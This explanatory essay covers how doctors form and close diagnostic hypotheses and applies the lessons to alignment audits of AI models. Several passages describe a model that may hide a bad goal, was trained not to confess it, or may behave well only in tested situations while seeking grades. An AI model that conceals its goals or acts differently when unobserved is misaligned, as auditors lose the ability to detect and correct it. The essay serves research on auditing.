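# Early hypotheses and premature closure in medical diagnosis, and what they imply for auditing the goals of AI models

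## What do a doctor's diagnosis and an audit of an AI model have in common?

A doctor diagnoses a patient by using observations, such as symptoms, physical signs and test results, to infer a cause that the doctor usually cannot observe. The inference is uncertain because most findings fit more than one disease. Psychologists and physicians have studied how doctors make diagnoses since the 1970s, and have found that doctors form a few hypotheses within minutes and seldom reach the right diagnosis if it is not among those first few.

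People who audit AI models face a similar problem. They can watch a model's behaviour in as many test conversations as they like, but they cannot directly observe the goals behind it, and several different goals could produce the same answers. An auditor who never thinks of the right goal is in roughly the same position as a doctor who never thinks of the right disease. How far the similarity extends is an empirical question. Researchers have studied doctors for half a century but auditors for only a few years, so most claims about auditors' mistakes are still inferences from medicine.

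### A patient with a painful knee

*Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning* (Bowen, 2006) describes a hypothetical patient, a 54-year-old man who woke in the night with the worst pain he has ever had, in his right knee. The knee was fine when he went to bed and is now swollen. The same thing happened nine months ago and two years ago, and the knee gave him no trouble between attacks.

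Two residents (qualified doctors still in training) see him separately. One has seen little of the man's disease and suggests an infection, new rheumatoid arthritis or Lyme disease, and also wonders about osteoarthritis. The other has seen the disease before and considers gout, infection, rheumatoid arthritis, and osteoarthritis with pseudogout, a condition that resembles gout.

Doctors call such a list of possible explanations for a patient's problem a differential diagnosis. They use it to decide what to ask and where to look. According to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), the clinician works out what the history and examination should show if the patient had each condition on the list, and then checks. A patient with an infected joint would probably have a fever and look ill, and might have a wound where bacteria got in. This man has no fever or wound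 and looks well. Rheumatoid arthritis tends to affect several joints, and his others are normal. Osteoarthritis brings a long decline, but his knee recovers completely between attacks. The diagnosis is gout, which comes on suddenly, hurts severely, often affects a single joint, and returns. It can affect the knee, although, as the experienced resident remarks, it more often affects the base of the big toe.

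The inexperienced resident had collected nearly the same facts: a red, swollen, tender knee, no injury and two earlier episodes. But gout was an omitted hypothesis, meaning it was not on the resident's first list (the hypotheses an investigator holds after the first few minutes or findings). Even with perfect testing for infection, arthritis and Lyme disease, the resident would have reached a wrong diagnosis or none.

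### Closure, anchoring and confirmation bias

Doctors have to stop investigating at some point. As the National Academies point out, they can treat a patient before they are certain of the diagnosis, once they have reduced the uncertainty enough to choose well. Premature closure is stopping too early. It is usually defined as reaching an initial diagnosis and then no longer considering reasonable alternatives, a definition that comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors.

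Anchoring is adjusting too little from an initial judgement when new evidence arrives. Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence that supports the hypothesis one already holds. Both differ from premature closure, though the three are often mentioned together. Premature closure is about when the inquiry ends, anchoring is about how far an opinion moves, and confirmation bias is about which evidence the doctor looks for and how much it counts. A doctor can close too early after weighing the evidence so far fairly, and an anchored doctor may investigate for too long. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, note that people who under-adjust collect more information than they need, because each result moves them less than it should.

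These faults can occur together in a real patient's care. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) reviews the case of a woman who came to an emergency department with a cough, weight loss and two months of worsening breathlessness. The emergency resident handed her over to the next doctor as a heart failure patient, and the hospital's problem list recorded heart failure with no alternatives. Her doctors showed confirmation bias by emphasizing a raised blood marker and a chest X-ray that seemed to show congestion, while giving little attention to her weight loss, which heart failure did not explain. They showed anchoring by keeping the diagnosis over the next days although her cough and breathlessness persisted. When two junior residents suggested a lung disease instead, the senior physician dismissed the idea and nobody raised it again, which is an example of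 premature closure.

On the fourth day her old medication lists arrived, and the team learned that she had been taking infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart scan came back normal, but a CT scan showed countless tiny nodules in her lungs. She died about two weeks later, and the autopsy found miliary tuberculosis, a form that spreads through the body. Faulty reasoning was only part of the problem. No interpreter helped when her son gave her history, and the heart scan had sat lost in a reading queue for days. The biases in a case are also much easier to name after an autopsy.

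The medical literature uses the terms loosely. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, defines closure as diagnosing on incomplete information and anchoring as failing to reconsider when information conflicts. UCSF's 2025 primer, *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, also defines them separately in its text but puts both in a single row of its table of biases. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) doubt that closure is a bias at all. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, they argue that it results from the confidence a doctor places in an early, misleading hypothesis. Their experiment suggests that the faults are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Medical students read a case faster when a misleading detail came at the start, which looks like closure. But the researchers concede that students might also have sped up if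 they were reading only to verify their first idea, which would be confirmation bias.

### What an alignment audit is

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether an AI model has goals or behaviours its developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems that audit other models, uses nearly the same definition. The auditor's evidence is mostly the model's answers to test prompts, sometimes with measurements of its internal activity. The same behaviour can fit several goals. Suppose a model gives careful, honest answers in every test. Its goal may be to help its users or to score well with whoever is grading it, and as long as both goals call for the same answers, more tests of the same kind will not separate them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues,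 2022) works out a formal version of this problem for reward functions, which assign a number to each step an agent can take. Two reward functions may lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which a reward function gives the same reward for everything. Every behaviour is then optimal, so the function fits whatever the agent does. These results concern idealised agents in simple mathematical environments and apply to language models only by analogy. Skalse and colleagues also observe that the ambiguity does not matter if all the candidates that fit the data lead to the same outcome in use. It matters to an auditor if a helpful model and a grade-seeking one would behave differently in a situation nobody tested.

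An old maxim attributed to the physician William Osler is that doctors should listen to the patient, who "is telling you the diagnosis". An auditor may be less able to rely on what a model says, because a model with a bad goal might also hide it. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their test models not to confess.

### Bayes's theorem and the missing hypothesis

Probability theory has a standard rule for revising an opinion in the light of new findings, Bayes's theorem. Write H for a hypothesis and F for the findings:

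P(H given F) = P(F given H) × P(H) ÷ P(F)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the findings. For a disease, a doctor might start from how common it is. P(F given H) is the probability of seeing these findings if the hypothesis is true. P(F) is the overall probability of the findings, calculated by multiplying the other two numbers for each hypothesis and adding the products. Dividing by P(F) makes the final probabilities sum to 100%. Elstein and Schwarz stress that the theorem sets a standard for how people should reason and doesn't describe how they do. They think only a minority of clinicians use it in daily practice.

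The sum must include every hypothesis that might be true, but in practice it includes only those somebody has thought of. In an invented case with four possible causes, A to D, cause A is common but explains the findings badly, while D is uncommon but explains them very well.

| Cause | Prior | Probability of the findings | Product | Result with D listed | Result with D left off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
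| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 24% | 91% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2% | 6% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1% | 3% |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 73% | not considered |

With D on the list, the products add up to 0.123, and D accounts for 73% of that. Without D, the doctor divides the whole prior probability among A, B and C, which raises their priors to about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. A then has a probability of 91% after the evidence is counted. The doctor has handled the evidence correctly, and A is fifteen times as probable as B with or without D on the list. The 91% is the correct probability for A if the cause must be A, B or C.

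More evidence of the same kind makes this worse. Suppose a second, independent set of findings has the same probabilities under each cause as the first. It fits A just as badly, but A's probability still rises from 91% to 98% because B and C fit even worse and no other causes are being considered.

The one warning sign is that the findings are improbable under every disease on the list. Their overall probability is about 0.04 without D and 0.12 with it. The last step of the calculation divides this number out, so a doctor who looks only at the final percentages will not see it. The sign is also faint at first, because any sufficiently detailed description of a patient is improbable under every disease, and even 0.12 is low. Without D to compare with, the doctor can only ask how often a patient with A would look like this. The answer is one in twenty after the first set of findings, which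 is odd but not alarming, and one in four hundred after the second. So the same data that push A up to 98% are also very unusual for a patient with A, and a doctor who notices this has good reason to ask what else it could be.

A doctor can sensibly keep some probability in reserve for "something I haven't thought of", but this precaution has limited value. To update the reserve, the doctor needs to know how probable the findings are under it, and nobody can know that for an unnamed disease. If the doctor sets aside 10% and guesses that the findings have a probability of 0.05, the same figure as for A, the reserve rises only to 13%, which leaves open whether the patient has a disease the doctor hasn't considered.

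### Generating a hypothesis and weighing it

A doctor can also get the wrong answer when D is on the list. Say the doctor favours A and judges the probability of the first set of findings under A to be 0.3 when it is really 0.05. A then comes out at 66% and D at 33%. This is a bad mistake, but the doctor can recover from it, because reading the second set of findings correctly raises D to 90%. If D were missing from the list, no findings could raise its probability until someone thought of it.

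A doctor can miss a diagnosis by never thinking of the right hypothesis, or by thinking of it and weighing it badly. Research on diagnosis has divided along roughly the same line. Elstein and Schwarz describe one tradition that treats diagnosis as selecting a hypothesis, where a typical error is never generating the right one, and another that treats it as revising an opinion, where the typical errors are misjudging prior probabilities and misjudging the evidence. Anchoring and confirmation bias are mainly faults of weighing, though a doctor who looks only for supporting evidence may also miss a finding that would have suggested a new hypothesis. In practice, doctors go back and forth between generating hypotheses and weighing them. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* describes a fast step that produces candidates by pattern recognition and a slower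 one that evaluates them, each altering the other as the case goes on.

The term "premature closure" is used for two kinds of error, which makes the medical evidence harder to interpret. Strictly, it means dropping alternatives after reaching a diagnosis. But *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* also applies it to cases where the physician may never have considered the correct diagnosis. A count of premature closures can therefore mix doctors who dismissed the right answer with doctors who never thought of it. The two groups need different help, because telling doctors to weigh the evidence more carefully will do little for those who haven't thought of the disease.

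The doctors treating the woman with tuberculosis made both kinds of error. Their first problem list contained only heart failure, because they had failed to generate other hypotheses. Two days later the junior residents suggested lung disease, which was a better idea, but the senior physician gave it almost no weight. The doctors added tuberculosis itself to the list only after the CT scan.

The arithmetic is the same for goals as for diseases, and there is some direct evidence that AI auditors can fail at generating hypotheses. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that turned up relevant evidence did not always help their auditing agents. They attribute this partly to the agents failing to turn the evidence into hypotheses.

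## How soon do clinicians form hypotheses, and do they add more later?

Medical textbooks from around 1970 told doctors to form hypotheses late. According to several summarised in *Training of Medical Students in a Problem-Solving Skill* (Allal, 1973), the doctor should take the history, examine the patient and order the tests, and only then analyse the facts and list the diseases that might explain them. One textbook compared this to scientific research, which it said should begin by "marshalling all the facts". It also said that a working diagnosis might occur to a doctor sooner, but did not treat this as central to the job.

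Researchers who watched doctors at work found that hardly any of them do this.

### Thinking aloud and watching the tape

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University in Canada began observing doctors. Both used simulated patients, people trained to act out a particular illness. Doctors can question and examine a simulated patient much as in an ordinary consultation, and researchers can show the same case to many doctors.

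An observer can't see the ideas behind a doctor's questions, so researchers asked doctors to describe their thinking. According to Norman's *Research in clinical reasoning* (2005), the Michigan State researchers encouraged doctors to think aloud. The McMaster researchers videotaped the consultation and then went through the tape with the doctor, who tried to recall their thoughts. The methods overlapped, though, because Allal, who worked on the Michigan State project, describes it as using prompted recall too. Howard Barrows of McMaster had also worked briefly with two of the Michigan State researchers on simulated patients in 1969, according to Barrows and Tamblyn's *Problem-Based Learning* (1980). The two groups' agreement is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had had no contact.

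Thinking aloud records ideas while they are fresh, but only the ones a person can put into words in time. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance may have nothing to report except its name. Talking might also change the thinking, for instance by making it more orderly. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, tested this on thirty medical students about to start their fourth year. All solved three simulated problems, some thinking aloud and others not. Thinking aloud had little overall effect on how well they did, but this result can't show that they voiced every idea they had.

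Prompted recall doesn't disturb the consultation, but the doctor already knows how the case went. A doctor who ended up diagnosing gout may sincerely remember having suspected it from the start, and may forget two or three ideas that were dropped. This hindsight would make the first list of hypotheses look more accurate than it was. Neither method can detect a hypothesis that influenced the doctor's questions without the doctor noticing.

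### The first few minutes

Both groups arrived at the same general account, in which the doctor forms several hypotheses within minutes and then tests them, much as in the case of the painful knee. Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method. The Michigan State group set out its version in *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978).

Allal, who had access to the project's data, reports that in three of its simulated cases, 95.2%, 81.8% and 100% of the doctors had begun forming hypotheses within five minutes. But they had already asked an average of 13.9, 20.8 and 7.4 questions before their first hypothesis. Over the whole of each case, they produced an average of 6.7, 7.0 and 4.2 hypotheses. In an earlier study by Barrows and a colleague, neurologists always had at least three hypotheses and sometimes five, and the ideas seemed to "pop" into their heads almost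 before the interview began.

Kassirer and Gorry (1978), in *Clinical Problem Solving*, also had experienced physicians think aloud while they questioned a simulated patient. These physicians, too, formed specific hypotheses early, from very few facts.

Allal suggests several reasons why doctors can't simply follow the textbooks. A person can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and a consultation produces far more. A hypothesis lets the doctor group them, so that a fever, a swollen knee and a recent cut can be remembered together as "infection". It also helps the doctor choose what to do next, because there are thousands of possible questions and time for perhaps a few dozen. Some patients also need treatment before anyone can finish a thorough examination.

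A drawback of this arrangement is that doctors may forget findings that don't belong to any of their hypotheses, as they did in two studies Allal cites. These may be exactly the findings a doctor needs when the true diagnosis is missing from the list. Allal warned in 1973 that early hypotheses could lead to premature closure. The proposed safeguards were to hold several competing hypotheses at once and to keep asking some routine questions whatever one suspects, so that unexpected facts can turn up.

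Later researchers reported that clinicians form hypotheses even sooner. Gale and Marsden found working hypotheses within 50 seconds. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) analyzed 119 primary care encounters. Physicians produced the correct hypothesis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of them and from the rest of the history in another 16%, leaving 6% for everything else. The physical examination and rapid laboratory tests did little to suggest correct hypotheses and were more useful for eliminating wrong ones.

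Emergency doctors often form hypotheses before they see the patient. In *How and when do expert emergency physicians generate and evaluate diagnostic hypotheses?* (2014), Pelaccia and colleagues used a modern version of the McMaster method, filming real emergencies from the doctor's point of view and then interviewing the doctor about the recording. The doctors generated an average of five hypotheses, most of them before meeting the patient or within the first five minutes. In *Insights into emergency physicians' minds* (2015), based on interviews with 15 experts, almost all the doctors had formed hypotheses from a few pieces of advance information, and those hypotheses guided what they looked for first. Within seconds of arriving, the doctors had also noticed the patient's breathing, skin colour, facial expression and position on the stretcher.

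All of this evidence relies on doctors' own accounts of their thinking. Recordings of what they say to patients avoid that problem, but include only the thoughts a doctor chooses to share. *Anatomy of diagnosis in a clinical encounter* recorded 28 urgent-care visits and found that in 24, the diagnostic process had begun before the point where doctors conventionally give a diagnosis.

Averaging these timings would be a mistake because five minutes was a cut-off that researchers chose, while the primary care figures describe how much the doctor knew, not how long it took. The 78% also depends on the setting. Many primary care patients have common complaints with common causes, and a doctor who hears "sore throat and a runny nose" will usually have the right idea immediately. A hospital specialist who sees only patients whom other doctors couldn't diagnose would presumably do much worse.

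Clinicians can also form hypotheses early and still wait to reach a conclusion. The emergency physicians interviewed by Pelaccia and colleagues ranked their hypotheses quickly but did not completely confirm or reject any of them until the test results came back.

### Does the first list decide the outcome?

Most early studies were of specialists, so it was unclear whether ordinary doctors worked the same way. Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982), in *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, picked 18 family physicians and 19 general internists (specialists in adult medicine) at random. The doctors saw simulated patients in a natural practice setting, and the patients' problems included four standard ones. The researchers watched 62 encounters, replayed the videotape of each to the doctor, and had the doctor go over the transcript.

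The doctors consistently formed several hypotheses early and used them to choose their questions, rather than working through a standard set of questions first. This pattern varied little from one problem to another. The accuracy of the final diagnosis depended to a significant degree on how quickly and accurately the doctor had formed hypotheses.

*Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation* (Weber, Böckenholt and colleagues, 1993) cites the study's best-known figures. Of the doctors whose first list contained the correct diagnosis, 96% went on to reach it, compared with only 14% of the rest. The study covered 62 encounters in all, so the 14% can represent only a handful of successes and is imprecise, but the gap is still very large.

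A gap this large could arise even if the first list had no effect on the outcome, because some cases are easier than others. For example, a study might include 400 easy encounters and 400 hard ones. In an easy encounter, the doctor has a 95% chance of putting the right diagnosis on the first list and an independent 95% chance of finishing with it. In a hard encounter, both chances are 5%. Doctors who don't list the right diagnosis at first can still think of it later.

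| | Right diagnosis on the first list | Right diagnosis not on the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Easy encounters | 361 of 380 succeed | 19 of 20 succeed |
| Hard encounters | 1 of 20 succeeds | 19 of 380 succeed |
| All encounters | 362 of 400 succeed (90.5%) | 38 of 400 succeed (9.5%) |

Each row of encounters has the same success rate in both columns, so adding the right diagnosis to a clinician's first list would not have helped anyone. A reader who looked only at the bottom row, with 90.5% against 9.5%, would wrongly conclude that the list was decisive.

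An encounter can be easy because the disease presents clearly or because the doctor knows it well. Barrows and colleagues used the same four problems throughout, so comparing only doctors who saw the same problem would help control for the first possibility, but the two percentages don't make that comparison. They also can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of knowledge, since a doctor who knows a disease well is more likely both to think of it and to interpret its tests correctly.

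Some evidence suggests that knowledge has an effect of its own. Joseph and Patel compared people who knew a lot about a case's field with people who knew less. Both groups generated accurate hypotheses, but the more knowledgeable group then spent its time confirming them, while the other group could not tell the alternatives apart and eliminate the wrong ones. Similarly, on one of Sprafka's problems, some low-scoring students had thought of the correct hypothesis and dropped it, and others had never thought of it.

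The invented example is extreme. A doctor has to think of a diagnosis before reaching it, but it is unclear how much thinking of it early matters. The best way to find out is to give the hypothesis to some doctors and not others. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* reviews trials of early suggestion lists in its introduction, and those trials found that doctors were more accurate with the lists. A doctor's first list of hypotheses therefore probably does affect the outcome, but by less than the difference between 96% and 14%.

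### Adding to the list

Summaries of the early research often say that doctors rarely add new hypotheses after their first few, but *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* (Hausmann, Zulian and colleagues, 2016), a more recent study of real patients, suggests otherwise. A psychology student shadowed 11 residents in a Zurich emergency department through 55 cases, noting each piece of information the residents gathered. After a resident's initial contact with the patient, the student asked which diagnoses the resident had considered. Once the patient had left, they reconstructed the whole sequence on a chart, the "decision process matrix", including how confident the resident had been at each stage.

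One of the charts concerns an 18-year-old man with abdominal pain and flu-like symptoms. The resident thought first of viral gastroenteritis and then of a lung infection. When the patient later mentioned that his hands or feet had been cold a couple of days before, the resident added a vascular problem. Further information ruled out the vascular problem and the lung infection, and the final diagnosis was gastroenteritis.

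Late additions like this were common. The residents considered an average of 3.2 diagnoses per case, 2.3 in an opening phase and 0.9 (28%) afterwards. They added at least one later diagnosis in 45% of cases.

The conflict with the older summaries may arise partly because the studies end the first list at different points. In Zurich, the opening phase covered an average of only 1.9 pieces of information. At Michigan State, doctors often asked a dozen questions before forming any hypothesis, and the usual cut-off was five minutes. An idea prompted by the fifth thing a patient says could therefore count as a late addition in Zurich but as part of the first list at Michigan State.

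Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a new hypothesis. If a doctor starts with "viral infection" and later settles on infectious mononucleosis, one researcher may call the later diagnosis a second hypothesis, while another may call it a more precise version of the first. Allal describes earlier studies in which neurologists moved from general ideas to specific ones. Allal also notes that doctors might go through several rounds of forming and testing hypotheses in difficult cases, which suggests that the early researchers did not consider the first list of hypotheses fixed.

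The cases matter too. In *Comparison of Physician Assistant and Medical Students' Clinical Reasoning Processes*, students worked through simulated patients online and listed possible diagnoses at the start and at the end. In one case they listed about 45% of the relevant diagnoses at first and 64% at the end. In another the share rose only from 43% to 48%. The same students, with the same software, added a good deal in one case and very little in the other. (The software exists to support students' reasoning, so they may have added more than they would have done alone.)

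Errors of recall could skew the Zurich figures in either direction. Residents going back over a case might mention possibilities they had barely considered, or remember thinking of the eventual diagnosis earlier than they did. Hausmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such errors, and say that interrupting the doctor to ask in real time would have disturbed the relationship with the patient.

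But much of the conflict disappears when we look at whether the late additions were right. In 48 of the 55 Zurich cases (87%), the final diagnosis was already among the hypotheses from the opening phase. A late addition could have been the final diagnosis only in the other seven. The residents made about 50 late additions, so at most about one in seven was the final diagnosis, compared with more than a third of the initial hypotheses. Doctors may add to their lists quite often and still seldom find the diagnosis that way, mostly because it is already on the list.

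The important cases for the patient are those in which the doctor doesn't start with the right diagnosis. For these, the Zurich results are more encouraging than the 14% from 1982. A senior physician who reviewed the records agreed with the residents' final diagnosis in 51 cases. Only 48 cases had the final diagnosis in the opening phase, so the residents must have reached the right one later in at least three of the other seven. Seven cases are very few, and the records of three of the 55 were incomplete. The "first list" was also much shorter than the one a doctor would have after five minutes, which left the residents more time to add the right diagnosis. Still, the results show that a doctor who starts without the right diagnosis can reach it later.

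Elstein and Schwarz think that many diagnostic problems are too complex for the initial set of hypotheses to include the answer, and that doctors should reformulate the problem as they learn more. But they also think a doctor can quickly become psychologically committed to one hypothesis, which makes reformulating the problem harder.

### Better hypotheses, not more or faster ones

The researchers of the 1970s had hoped to discover what good diagnosticians do differently, so that medical schools could teach it, but the results were disappointing. Norman, who belonged to the McMaster group, writes that subjects at every level were doing much the same thing. Both students and experienced doctors formed a few hypotheses within minutes and tested them. The experts differed in generating "not more, not quicker, but better hypotheses".

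Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, looked for changes in students' reasoning as they gained experience. They observed 22 students once a year from before their hospital training until their first year after graduating, and compared random samples from three classes with a group of doctors. Everyone examined a simulated patient and then reviewed the videotape. The more advanced students made better diagnoses and treatment decisions, but most measures of how they reasoned were unrelated to their level of training. The one exception was a score for the content of their hypotheses, which rose with training and was associated with better results.

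The claim that experts form no more hypotheses than beginners, and form them no sooner, is probably too strong as a rule about all doctors. In *The diagnostic process in primary care* (1987), internists generated more hypotheses than family physicians, and more specific ones, and tended to consider ideas close to the final diagnosis sooner, though the study compared two specialties rather than experts with beginners. Elstein and Schwarz also say that some novices have trouble getting beyond collecting data to considering possibilities. In familiar situations, experts often seem to recognise the disease without explicitly testing hypotheses, and save that more laborious method for difficult cases.

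It is less clear what makes a hypothesis "better", apart from being right. Perhaps experts start with broader ideas, which are harder to get wrong. Sisson, Donnelly and colleagues (1991) proposed that physicians begin with less specific hypotheses than students, and set out to compare the opening hypotheses of 32 practising physicians and 39 third-year students. But Allal found that the Michigan State doctors often held a general hypothesis and a very specific one at the same time, which doesn't fit a simple rule of that kind.

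Success on one case was also a weak predictor of success on the next. Norman puts the typical correlation between a person's results on two different problems at 0.1 to 0.3, which means one result accounts for only 1% to 9% of the variation in the other. The Michigan State group called this content specificity. If diagnosis were mainly a general skill, the same people should have come out near the top each time. Elstein and Schwarz conclude that accuracy depends less on a doctor's strategy than on mastery of the subject matter. A doctor who knows chest pain thoroughly may therefore start with a poor list of hypotheses for a rash.

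## Why do some diagnoses never come to mind?

Some diagnoses never come to mind because the doctor has never heard of the disease, but doctors also fail to think of diseases they know well enough to describe. Psychologists treat a doctor's first list of possible diagnoses as the result of a search through memory. The patient's findings bring only some diseases to mind, and the doctor eventually stops searching.

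### Common diseases first

Weber and colleagues, who cited the figures of 96% and 14%, also ran their own experiment. They gave 84 family doctors in Wales three case histories and asked for a list of possible diagnoses for each, which produced 252 lists. Each history came in 16 versions with different information, so the researchers could see whether the diagnoses changed with it.

The histories could fit common, mild conditions or rarer, more serious ones. In 198 of the lists (79%), the doctor began with a common, mild diagnosis. This is usually sensible. Most headaches are harmless, for example, so a family doctor does well to think of migraine before a brain tumour. But in 30% of the lists, the doctor left out the rarer, more serious diagnosis.

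Some of those doctors may have thought of the grave disease and judged it too unlikely to mention. A list can't show whether the doctor dismissed a missing disease or never thought of it, so forgetting could account for at most 30%.

Doctors were also more likely to list a diagnosis if they had already seen a similar case. They may have remembered the earlier patient, but researchers can't randomly assign doctors' past cases, so they can't easily rule out other explanations. A doctor who has seen a rare disease may also have read more about it afterwards, or may work somewhere it is more common.

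Some doctors gave longer lists than others, and extra information did not change the length, though it could have suggested more diseases or ruled some out. *Option generation in decision making* reviews experiments outside medicine in which people had to list possibilities, such as what might be wrong with a car. They too differed greatly in how many they produced, and in most of the studies their expertise made no significant difference. A better predictor, at least for complex problems, was how easily a person produces ideas of any kind, which psychologists measure by asking for alternative uses of an object. A long differential diagnosis may therefore reflect the doctor's habits more than the difficulty of the case.

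### When the search stops

Doctors in the Welsh experiment named an average of 2.8 diagnoses before the first grave one and about 0.1 after it. If the grave diagnosis had fallen at a random place in the list, there would have been an average of about 1.45 others on each side of it. An average of 0.1 means that at least nine in ten of these lists ended with the grave diagnosis.

This looks like a stopping rule in which doctors add diagnoses until they have named a serious one. The rule makes some sense, because the most dangerous possibility often determines what a doctor does next, such as ordering an urgent scan, and another harmless explanation would not change that. But two grave diseases may fit the same patient, and a doctor who stops at the first will not think of the second.

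The figures have other possible explanations. Doctors may have listed diseases in order of likelihood, in which case the rare one would come last whether or not it was serious. Or they may have been able to keep only about four diseases in mind, with the grave one last if they thought of it at all. Lists without a grave diagnosis could help test these explanations. They should be longer than the others if naming a grave disease ends the search, but about the same length if doctors stop because they can't keep more diseases in mind. The two averages can't settle this, nor do they explain why so many doctors stopped without naming anything grave.

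Similarly, radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another, an effect known as satisfaction of search. The name comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists feel satisfied once they have found something and stop looking. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that the effect can account for up to a third of certain reading errors.

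Nobody tested the theory for about thirty years, and the first test went against it. Researchers took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and added an artificial nodule to half of them. Radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the nodule was there, but they spent just as long on the image. A later study tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so they had failed to recognise these rather than stopped searching too early to see them.

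Adamo and colleagues discuss two explanations for missed targets that don't require people to stop searching early. After finding one target, people may look for more like it and overlook anything different. Or the first target may take up attention and working memory, leaving less for the rest of the image. There is evidence for both, but neither explains every miss. Even when a second target is identical to the first, people are still more likely to miss it than if it were the only one.

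The newest evidence makes early stopping look more important again. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, point out that the total time spent on an image includes examining and reporting the first find. A radiologist could therefore cut the remaining search short without changing the total. In an earlier study of chest CT scans, which show the body in slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, but their total time did not differ significantly.

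Hollingworth and colleagues therefore designed a task in which they could subtract the reporting time. Sixty people with no radiology training looked for faint faces in photographs of forests, with an average of 30 seconds for each photograph. Each one contained an easy face, a hard face, both or neither. People found the hard face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% of the time when there was also an easy one. They also gave up sooner after finding an easy face. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one.

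The measured size of such an effect depends on which scenes are counted. Counting only the scenes in which someone found the easy face first excludes those in which the "hard" face was easy enough to spot first. The remaining hard faces are therefore harder to find, and people would seem to do worse even if the first find had no effect. After correction for this, the expected rate of finding the hard face was 55%. The actual rate was 46%, so a real effect remained.

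People who searched longer after finding an easy face tended to show a smaller effect, but the correlation was modest (−0.32), so differences in persistence account for only about a tenth of the variation in the effect between people. In a further test at a congress in Vienna, 18 radiologists found 69% of the hard faces when no easy face was present and 50% when one was. The group was small, and searching for faces in a forest may differ from searching for tumours in a lung. Early stopping is probably a substantial cause of missed second targets, but it is one of several.

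The comparison with the Welsh doctors is loose. A second lesion is in the image alongside the first, whereas a disease the doctor hasn't thought of is usually an alternative to those on the list, and the doctor has to search memory to find it. In both cases, people may stop because they have found something good enough, even though they haven't looked everywhere. Expectations also matter. In one experiment that Adamo and colleagues review, people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first.

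### Knowing a disease and not thinking of it

The eye-tracking results have a counterpart in diagnosis. A doctor can have all the necessary findings in view, know the disease they point to, and still not think of it. Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues observed doctors doing this in *LCS*, a 1984 study.

The twelve participants came from the University of Minnesota's medical school. Four were students who had just finished a six-week course in children's heart disease and had each been responsible for 25 to 30 patients. Four were trainees who had seen about 150. The other four counted as experts. Two of them were senior trainees who had seen about 400 patients, and two were faculty members with more than 20 years of practice, who guessed that they had seen between 5,000 and 10,000.

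All twelve worked through the same four cases, taken from real patients' records. They read each case aloud, one finding at a time, and said whatever they were thinking. They could look back at earlier findings but not ahead. The researchers asked for their hunches at four points, and at the end asked for a diagnosis and up to two alternatives.

Some were garden-path cases, in which early findings point strongly to a wrong diagnosis that later findings contradict. All twelve doctors were likely to start with the same wrong diagnosis, which made them easier to compare. When a later finding contradicted it, the researchers could see whether a doctor gave it up and what other diagnoses came to mind.

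Case 1 was a boy with subvalvular aortic stenosis, a narrowing just before the valve at the outlet from the left side of the heart. The narrowing can also be at the valve itself (valvular) or just beyond it (supravalvular). The valvular kind is by far the most familiar to students, and the boy's file contained strong signs of it, a murmur and a vibration that a doctor could feel on the chest. But a narrowed valve usually clicks as it opens, and the boy's heart made no click.

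Only four of the twelve, two trainees and the two faculty members, got this right. The other eight chose the valvular kind. Six of them never mentioned the subvalvular kind, although interviews afterwards confirmed that all six could describe it.

The eight also handled the missing click in different ways:

| What they made of the missing click | Never mentioned the right diagnosis | Mentioned it |
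|---|---|---|
| Counted it in favour of the valvular kind | 1 | 1 |
| Never considered it in relation to the valvular kind | 2 | 0 |
| Counted it against the valvular kind, but kept that diagnosis | 3 | 1 |

The two people in the top row had their facts wrong. The two in the middle row hadn't yet thought of any kind of aortic stenosis when they read that there was no click, so the finding meant nothing to them, and they didn't go back to it later. A doctor can overlook a finding because they only later think of the hypothesis that would make it important.

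The bottom row is the most surprising, because these four noticed the problem and carried on anyway. Two of them, a student and a trainee, were reassured when an X-ray showed an enlarged aorta, the great artery leading out of the heart. They seem to have believed that the narrow valve enlarges the aorta, which then makes the click. On that view, an X-ray of the aorta is better evidence than the click, and the student even supposed that whoever examined the boy had misjudged the sound. But the narrow valve directly causes both the enlarged aorta and the click, so a doctor should expect both. The mistake came from the students' introductory textbook, in which James Moller, one of the four researchers, had stated or strongly implied the wrong order of causes.

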